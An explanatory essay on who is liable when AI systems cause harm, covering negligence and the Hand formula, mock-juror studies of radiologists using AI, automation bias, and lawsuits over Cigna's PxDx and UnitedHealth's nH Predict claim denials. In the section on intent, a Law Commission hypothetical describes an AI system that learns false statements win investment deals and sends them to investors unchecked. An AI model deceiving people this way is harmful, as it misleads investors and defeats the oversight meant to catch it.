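# Autonomy, intent and accountability in AI decision-making: how human oversight affects who is liable

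## Autonomy, oversight, intent and liability explained

Liability law for decisions by artificial intelligence (AI) determines who must pay compensation or face prosecution when an AI system harms someone. AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, according to *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform there. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a victim has to find a person or company to hold responsible. Most of the rules for doing that depend on what a person intended, knew, controlled or should have foreseen. They get harder to apply as systems gain autonomy, meaning the extent to which a system chooses its own actions without a person deciding or approving each one.

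Suppose a company hires an accounting firm to pay its bills, and the firm uses an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over several steps. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money. One day it confuses two suppliers with nearly the same name and pays £1,000 to the wrong one, which goes bankrupt before anyone asks for the money back. The right supplier still wants its £1,000, so the company pays twice. The company can try to recover its loss from the accounting firm, which is the deployer (the party that puts the system into use), or from the software house that built the agent, which is the developer.

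Suppose a clerk at the firm must approve each payment before it goes out, so there is a human in the loop. The company can then point to a human mistake, because the clerk could have compared the name on the invoice with the name on the account and did not. It can sue the firm for breach of contract or for the clerk's carelessness.

With a human on the loop, the agent makes payments by itself while a supervisor watches the outgoing payments on a screen and can halt them. The company can still sue the firm, but its case now depends on what the supervisor could realistically have done. The case would be strong if the supervisor had received an alert and had ten minutes to act on it. If the payment was one of four hundred lines scrolling past, the fault lies more with the managers who expected one person to watch them all.

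With the human out of the loop, nobody watches the individual payments. No clerk or supervisor made a mistake with this one, so a company that wants to prove carelessness has to look at the firm's earlier decision to use this agent for this work without checks. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes this shift for agents that nobody can feasibly oversee, and it covers the choice to keep using the agent as well as the choice to adopt it. The developer also becomes a more attractive defendant, particularly if it knew that the agent mixed up similar names and never warned the firm.

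### The grounds of liability

The company's most direct claim is for breach of contract. If the firm promised to pay the right supplier and paid another, it has broken its promise, regardless of anyone's state of mind. But many service contracts promise only reasonable care, and then the company must still prove that the firm was careless.

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms under English law (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). It does not bind the courts, and its drafters, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, limited it to harms that nobody caused deliberately (*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*).

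Where there is no contract, the main route to liability is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable harm. The claimant need not prove any state of mind. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so a defendant who meant well can still be negligent. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of the Legal Statement by the law firm Burges Salmon, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, but the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not, at least for uses that it could not foresee or that others tested too little.

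A claimant's own carelessness can reduce the award. Lawyers call this contributory negligence, or comparative fault where the court divides responsibility by percentage. The Legal Statement, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the example of a user "failing to intervene when errors first emerged". A company that noticed one wrong payment in March and said nothing would recover less for the wrong payments in April.

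Under strict liability, a defendant must pay whether or not it was careless, so its state of mind again doesn't matter. The best-known related form is product liability, a manufacturer's liability for harm from a defective product, which is less strict than its reputation suggests. Herbosch explains that under American law, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. A claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Most AI errors are closer to design defects. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make liability strict in many AI cases, but no established case law does so yet.

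None of this helps recover the lost £1,000. American product liability excludes purely financial loss, and negligence sometimes does too. According to the Law Gazette, a speaker at the Legal Statement's launch said that Britain's strict liability regime, under the Consumer Protection Act, does not cover pure software. The result would be different if the agent were built into a machine that crushed somebody's hand.

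Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of a relationship, such as that between employer and employee. An employer can be vicariously liable without being at fault, but the employee must have committed a wrong, with whatever state of mind that wrong requires. Nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because it is not a legal person, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's account of the Legal Statement. If the careless clerk sends the money, the firm is liable even if it trained and supervised that clerk perfectly. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, a claimant without a contract must prove that the firm itself was careless.

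### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Most crimes, and a few civil claims, require a particular state of mind. Intent is the most demanding, and means acting with the purpose of causing a result or with near certainty that it will follow. Some offences require knowledge instead. For perjury, the witness must have known the statement was false or believed it was untrue. Recklessness falls between intent and carelessness. It means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person may never have thought about the risk. A few crimes require only carelessness, such as causing death by careless driving.

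The mistaken payment in the example is not a crime, because nobody intended or foresaw it. The Law Commission discusses a harder case under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to persuade someone to enter an investment agreement. A hypothetical company uses an AI system to write to investors. The system learns that false statements win more agreements and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages before they are sent.

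Whether the company knew a statement was false depends on what people knew, so information held by the system does not count. A company generally has a guilty mind only through attribution, which means treating a particular person's knowledge or acts as the company's own, and here no person knew. The prosecution would therefore have to prove recklessness, meaning that the company was aware the system might send false statements and unreasonably let it run. The company knew the system was sending statements but was unaware of any particular one, and if testing had gone well, the risk may have looked remote. The Law Commission concludes that there might be no criminal liability, even though investors were deceived.

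In this example, a company that checks nothing is harder to convict than one whose employee reads the messages and lets them go out, because that employee would have the knowledge the offence requires. But once an investor complains and a manager leaves the system running, that manager is aware of the risk, and recklessness becomes much easier to prove.

Knowledge can also matter in civil law. If the accounting firm held its client's money on trust, the company might pursue the supplier that wrongly received it. To win a claim for "knowing receipt", it would have to prove the supplier knew the money came from a breach of trust.

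### Control and foreseeability

Oversight matters because it can make a person able to foresee a harm and stop it, and negligence depends on both. Courts do not impose liability merely for failing to oversee a machine. The clerk can see the invoice and refuse it. The supervisor sees less and has less time. The manager who set up an unwatched agent saw none of the payments, but could foresee that some would go wrong and could have limited what the agent was allowed to pay.

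A person can have formal control over an AI system but little real control. Someone who cannot follow how a system reached its output can only check the output by independent means, as Herbosch notes, and sometimes there are none. Matching a supplier's name to an account is easy, but checking a system that reads medical scans takes years of training, and even trained people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that merely adding a human does not guarantee accountability.

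Control is also divided along the supply chain. In the Law Commission's example of an AI diagnostic tool, the healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design. The company that prepared the training data may have greatly influenced the tool's behaviour, though it has no contact with patients. It is unclear what duties each of them owes the patient.

Defendants' argument that nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do is weaker than it sounds, because English negligence law does not require that anyone foresaw how an accident would happen, or even thought it likely. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passed an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons that nobody can establish. The foreseeability requirement is met because a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might foreseeably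 hurt the child. The makers could still escape liability, but only by showing that they took all reasonable precautions. The Law Commission also sees a difficulty if "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected", because every harm then counts as foreseeable and the requirement no longer separates the cases that deserve liability from those that do not.

Herbosch reaches a similar view for American law, where only the category of harm must be foreseeable. The argument assumes that systems do specific tasks and therefore fail in recognisable ways, an assumption that is becoming less accurate. It holds for an agent that pays invoices, which will sometimes pay the wrong party, but less so for the agents Mukherjee and Chang describe, which negotiate prices with suppliers, reroute shipments and reschedule production. Herbosch accepts that greater autonomy may eventually make even the category of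 harm unpredictable.

When a system keeps learning after release, its behavior becomes harder to control and foresee. Suppose the invoice agent adjusts itself to the clerk's approvals. For six months the clerk approves near-matches between names without comment, and the agent starts to accept near-matches as good enough. The developer tested an earlier version and doesn't control the current one. The firm never touched the code and may not know that the clerk's approvals were training the agent. Each can blame the other, and a claimant in an American product liability case faces a further difficulty, because the defect must have existed when the product came under the buyer's control.

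The defendants may still be liable. A firm that knows its agent learns can foresee that the agent's behaviour will drift, and can retest or freeze it. Herbosch argues that careful developers should keep accurate performance logs, especially for agents that learn in use or receive updates. A firm without logs will also struggle to show that it was careful.

### How much oversight reasonable care requires

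Checking everything would defeat the purpose of automation, so a court has to decide how much checking is reasonable. The classic test is the negligence formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about an absent overseer decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York.

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay off a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours when a tug's deckhand and a shipping line's harbour master adjusted her ropes badly. She broke loose, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her, and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to guard against such accidents depended on the probability of a breakaway (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent when B is less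 than P times L.

Hand counted the attendant's loss of freedom as part of the burden, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He still held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. He then considered whether that person could have prevented each loss. The men adjusting the ropes would have ignored any protest, so the absence did not contribute to the breakaway, and the owner recovered all of the collision damage. But an attendant would have found the leak and called the two tugs nearby, which had pumps, so the owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. The shipping line and the tug company also bore a third each, the shipping line because it was liable for its harbour master's negligence.

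The same reasoning applies to the invoices. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments a year, 0.5% of them are wrong, and each error loses £1,000. The 50 errors would lose £50,000 a year, while human review at £2 per payment would cost £20,000.

It is tempting to compare £20,000 with £50,000 and conclude that the firm must review. But a reviewer does not catch everything, and the right comparison is with the loss that review would prevent:

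| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Does reasonable care require review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £30,000 | £20,000 | Yes |
| 40% | £20,000 | £20,000 | Break-even |
| 20% | £10,000 | £20,000 | No |

Review is required when B < *r* × P × L, where *r* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. A firm could therefore defend itself by proving that its reviewers caught few errors, which is an awkward result. A claimant could reply that the firm should have trained them better or given them fewer payments to check.

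The answer also depends on which payments the firm reviews. Suppose 1,000 of the payments go to suppliers with easily confused names and contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewing only those costs £2,000. Even the reviewer who catches 20% of errors prevents £8,000 of loss, so the formula requires this review. Reviewing the other 9,000 payments would cost £18,000, and the reviewer who catches 60% would prevent only £6,000 of loss.

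The agent's accuracy also affects liability. If its error rate fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would prevent £18,000 of losses but cost £20,000, so there would no longer be a duty to review every payment. The remaining 30 victims would have no claim based on the lack of review.

A claimant must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm would more likely than not have been avoided if the defendant had taken care. Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of errors, and review costs £20,000 and would prevent £22,500 of harm. Skipping review is then negligent, but each victim can show only a 45% chance that it would have caught the error that harmed them, so on those figures alone every claim fails. Some American courts avoid this result by compensating the lost chance itself. They do so mainly in medical malpractice cases, and Herbosch points out that victims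 of AI harm elsewhere would struggle to rely on this approach.

Strict liability would not change the firm's decision about which reviewer to pay for. It would still pay £20,000 for the 60% reviewer to avoid £30,000, and it would still not pay for the 20% reviewer. But the firm would bear the cost of errors that get through, which under negligence falls on the victims once the firm has taken reasonable care. This would also give the firm a reason to consider how many payments it lets the agent handle.

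Some scholars object to adding up losses across people, which makes the formula treat fifty strangers losing £1,000 each the same as one bank losing £50,000. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls this aggregation ethically controversial. It proposes comparing people in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss.

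Suppose the developer built the agent with care, the accounting firm chose it sensibly, and reviewing the payment would have cost more than it was worth, but the agent still paid a stranger for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Someone has lost £1,000, and nobody seems fairly to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004.

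## Radiologists who read scans with AI

There is little room for a responsibility gap when radiologists use AI, because a named doctor makes the diagnosis. The software marks a suspicious area on the scan or gives it a score, and the radiologist looks at the images and writes the report. The radiologist has years of training, can see the images the AI analyzed and can ignore its output. If an error in the report harms a patient, the patient can sue the radiologist for negligence.

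Doctors must meet a professional standard of reasonable care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) that a physician traditionally has to "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other physicians. Expert witnesses tell the jury what that requires. Courts in some jurisdictions now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

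A standard of care based on custom is hard to apply while some hospitals use AI and others don't. According to Sánchez's (2026) review of the clinical evidence, *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors are not negligent merely for working without AI, because using it is not yet customary. That may change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that a physician could be negligent for not using a tool that has become highly accurate or standard.

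The law is less clear about what doctors who do have AI must do with its output, and courts have decided few such cases. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 *BMJ* opinion article that Sánchez cites. Most of the evidence on how juries would react comes from experiments.

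### Missing what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, a radiology professor at Brown University, and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments and published it in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after delayed treatment. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, and Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

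| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. In the fifth version, the AI found the bleed and participants learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein said that people who know AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who disagree with it.

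The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but when an AI caught the bleed, the share of readers siding with the patient was about 18 percentage points higher. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". An AI that also missed the bleed may not have helped the radiologist much. In that version 50% sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no AI, but each version had at most about 260 readers, so the gap could be chance.

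Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic and become more forgiving when they learn that it makes mistakes. This could explain why participants sympathized with a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but it does not explain the fall from 50% to 33%, because in that case the radiologist and the AI agreed. If the false omission rate was low, participants may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

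In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the same group tested whether the radiologist's routine affects how people judge liability. They gave 282 participants the brain-bleed case, and this time the AI always flagged the scan. One radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, while the other looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. Both concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the first radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 53% for the second, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

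The second radiologist missed the abnormality on both readings but was still judged less harshly. The researchers did not test why, though reading a scan twice plausibly looks more careful than reading it once. But a hospital that made its radiologists read each scan before and after the AI would lose some of the time that AI saves. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut reading work by 44%, compared with standard reading by two radiologists. It is also unknown whether a double read protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, according to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal.

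### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following unusual AI recommendations, because it favors standard care. Tobia and colleagues turned the scholars' example into an experiment in March 2020. An ovarian cancer patient needs chemotherapy, and the hospital's AI recommends either the usual dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a lower score means a higher risk of liability.

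Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American adults in 2023 and added German adults and physicians. The physicians stood in for court-appointed experts, who often decide German malpractice cases.

| The AI advises | The doctor gives | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
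|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Usual dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Usual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

In 2020, a doctor who ignored the AI's unusual dose and gave the normal one scored lower than a doctor who followed the AI. In 2023, the two scored about the same. Standard care helped only when the AI had recommended it. If Price and his co-authors were right about juries, the doctor who gave the normal dose should have been safe in both years.

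Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication, and the pattern did hold, but the effect was much smaller. Rejecting the AI's advice to give the usual dose lowered the doctor's score by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.71 in 2023. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited through different survey companies, so their results are only loosely comparable. The German physicians were more lenient than the public and scored the two doctors who followed the AI almost equally. There were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals.

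### From mock jurors to real verdicts

The participants in these studies read a short text and answered a question, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model this. Expert testimony could matter a great deal in radiology, because the defence's expert would tell the jury about the AI's error rate, and Bernstein's results suggest that such information changes people's judgments. The patient's expert would argue that any competent radiologist should have seen the bleed.

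Jurors also receive instructions on the law and have to decide whether the treatment caused the harm, as well as whether the doctor was careful. Tacconelli's participants were told to assume that it had, which is often the hardest thing to prove in court. A patient with a large bleed, for example, might have suffered brain damage even after a prompt diagnosis.

Jury deliberation could widen the differences between conditions. If 75% of the population would side with the patient, a majority of twelve randomly drawn jurors would favor the patient before deliberating about 95% of the time. If 53% of the population would, this happens about 47% of the time. So if the initial majority usually prevailed, the 22-point gap in the double-read study would become a gap of about 48 points in verdicts. Discussion might instead bring out doubts that a lone survey respondent never considers, and nobody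 has tested the effect of deliberation in AI cases.

Real jurors may also be harsher than survey respondents in one respect. Once someone points out an abnormality on an image, laypeople can see it too, and they find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. The radiologist Leonard Berlin observed this long before modern AI, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* connects it to hindsight bias. An AI's mark on the scan would show the jury where to look.

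Most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, but the expected verdict still affects what the parties settle for. Rough estimates of that verdict are therefore useful to hospitals and insurers.

### How often doctors follow a wrong AI

The studies of jurors suggest that doctors are legally safer agreeing with AI, and experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often agree with it even when it is wrong. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. The researchers made up a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and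 under 20% when it was wrong, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 45.5%.

These numbers overstate the problem in practice. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The numbers also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how many of the mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

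In a study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers from the British breast-screening service read 60 mammograms without help, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool while cameras tracked their eyes. Of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. They also looked at these images slightly less intently when using the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers were correct more often with the AI (39%) than without it (21%), according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a clinic would see.

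*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports larger numbers from a trial in lung pathology, where doctors examine tissue rather than scans. The trial covers 5,264 diagnoses that pathologists made with AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93. Most of these matches are not clear evidence of automation bias, because doctors tend to misdiagnose the same cases as the AI. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had changed from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, while 477 diagnoses changed from incorrect to correct.

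The bias can also appear after a correct reading. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation, trainees in breast imaging changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the image correctly and the AI's risk estimate was wrong.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines second readers, who check a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI first reader as with a human one, although overall accuracy was lower with the AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians did about equally badly with wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so doctors may be inclined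 to take advice whatever its source.

### The doctor's bind

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI looks careless, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury the AI's recorded warning, while one who follows a wrong AI may look as though they never checked. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* considers a physician in Japan who suspects an abnormality, sees that the AI has found none, and withdraws the finding. A 2018 notice from the Japanese health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility with the physician, so "the AI disagreed" would be a weak defence, and a weaker one if the physician had noted the original suspicion.

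Grayson Baird, a co-author of Bernstein's studies, argues that disagreeing with AI now has such bad consequences for radiologists that they have an incentive not to do it. When a radiologist doubts an AI flag, the cautious response is to order another scan, which costs money and worries the patient. According to Sánchez, nobody has yet measured whether AI increases this defensive testing.

Fear of liability also does not push doctors to look hardest where patients most need it. Chen's readers did worst on cancers that the AI had failed to mark. In Bernstein's brain-bleed case, participants were most forgiving of the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too, and only a third sided with the patient once they knew the AI's false omission rate.

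Telling doctors that they are responsible may not help either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians in China diagnose ten written cases, with advice from a language model after their first attempt. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right 59.6% of the time, against 59.2% in a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers were right 49.6% of the time, although that drop could be chance. The only clear improvement, to 71.7%, came from reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The study had 24 physicians per group and used no images, so it is weak evidence about radiology. Such a reminder would also never appear for a tumor that both the doctor and the AI had missed.

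The *BMJ* article gives more practical advice. It recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation on grounds other than the AI's output, and that they write down their reasons. A radiologist who noted why a marked shadow was probably an artifact can show a jury that reasoning, even if the shadow was a tumor.

### Claims against hospitals and AI makers

A hospital can be vicariously liable when a radiologist it employs is negligent. A claim that the hospital itself was careless would depend on how it chose, tested and monitored the AI. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at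 a time could not have noticed these error rates, but a hospital could have by testing the model on its own records.

The hospital also decides how its radiologists work. If it told them to read each scan once, with the AI's marks already showing, the patient's lawyer could ask why. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors may also need to check that they can still do so. At four Polish endoscopy centers, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop.

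A patient in the United States who sues the maker over a design defect would most obviously propose a lower threshold for marking a scan as the safer alternative. Chen's team urges makers to put reducing missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false alarms. The maker would reply that more marks slow radiologists down, as the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. It would also matter whether the maker had told the hospital how often the AI missed cancers.

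The patient must then prove that the AI's mistake caused the harm, and the maker will argue that the radiologist would have missed the tumor anyway. By the figures in Chen's study, radiologists miss 29 of every 100 cancers that the AI fails to mark when they read without it, and 61 when they read with it. The AI therefore accounts for about 32 of the 61 misses (52%), which barely meets the "more likely than not" standard. In the lung pathology trial, only 12 of the 93 errors that matched the AI's (13%) were changes from a correct diagnosis, and a claim resting on that figure would fail. A reading that the radiologist recorded before seeing the AI's result would be much better evidence, because it would show whether the radiologist had found the tumor unaided.

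## Approval in name only at Cigna and SCHUFA

The radiologists in those experiments looked at the scans, but in two other disputes the person with the final say may never have considered the decision. Cigna, an American health insurer, had doctors sign refusals to pay for tests that a computer had flagged. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculated scores that banks relied on when they turned borrowers down. Both companies pointed to a human decision-maker, and the courts asked how much that person had actually decided.

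### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

American health insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary, and many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors spent almost no time on this review. The company's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checked the procedure on each bill against a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the procedure was on the list, Cigna could pay automatically. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

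Internal documents showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over those two months.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

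Ordinary review of claims for one nerve test would have cost Cigna more than it saved. In 2014 Cigna was paying all of these claims without looking at the files, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told PropPublica that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor review, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

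### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a California federal court, suing on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their main claim was under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, which makes the company that decides claims a fiduciary that must follow the plan's terms and act in the members' interests. The patients alleged that Cigna's plans promised a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that PxDx made the decision instead. Cigna replied that a medical director had decided, because the patients' own complaint described doctors using the system to deny claims.

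Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reply in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of its own plan. Drozd held that even under the most deferential standard, Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because that reading contradicts the plan's plain language.

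The patients also relied on a California statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed health professional, deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna gave the same answer, and Drozd rejected it for the same reasons. He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

Neither claim requires proof of what anyone at Cigna intended or knew. A former official told ProPublica that the people who conceived the program thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. That would matter a great deal if the patients had to prove recklessness, but they need only show that a doctor did not make the decision. Cigna also cannot argue, as a negligence defendant could, that careful review would have cost more than the errors it prevented, because if the plan promised a doctor's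 decision, Cigna had to provide one whatever it cost.

The patients do not have to show that a doctor would have paid their claims, either. But winning may not get them their money back. Drozd dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. He allowed them to amend it, but they chose not to. They still want Cigna to give up its gains from PxDx, but the only remedy Drozd confirmed was available under ERISA is an order to change how Cigna handles claims.

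Patients may also struggle to find out who or what rejected their claims. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, and two other plaintiffs lost their right to challenge PxDx. Cigna filed a sworn statement that every PxDx denial comes with a particular letter and that the three had not received one. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed the system's role, but had no evidence.

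Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and no court has yet decided whether they are. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

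PxDx seems to be a simple matching list, with far less autonomy than the AI systems that radiologists use. That helps Cigna in one respect, because people wrote the coverage policies the list is based on, drawing on medical research. If a policy lists a test as useless for an illness, a doctor who reads the patient's file may have little to add. But a policy sets out in advance what is usually necessary, and the file may show why a particular patient is an exception. Former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked information as basic as the patient's gender.

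By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The parties have proposed to finish arguing over whether to approve the class in March 2027, and the court has set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

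### UnitedHealth and California's law on physicians

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, the insurer behind many private Medicare plans, over a tool called nH Predict. It estimates how much more care a patient leaving hospital will need, based on similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it in place of physicians, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, lost coverage after about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

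In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* dismissed part of the suit against UnitedHealth but let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both concern coverage terms that, again, said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth had argued that federal Medicare law displaced the claims, but Tunheim disagreed on these two, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* explains.

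An insurer could respond to both rulings by deleting the promise from its documents. California's statute prevents that for the plans it covers. Drozd observed that Californians can no longer buy cheaper insurance that lets anyone or anything other than a licensed professional make these decisions. But federal law exempts plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, so their members depend much more on what the documents say.

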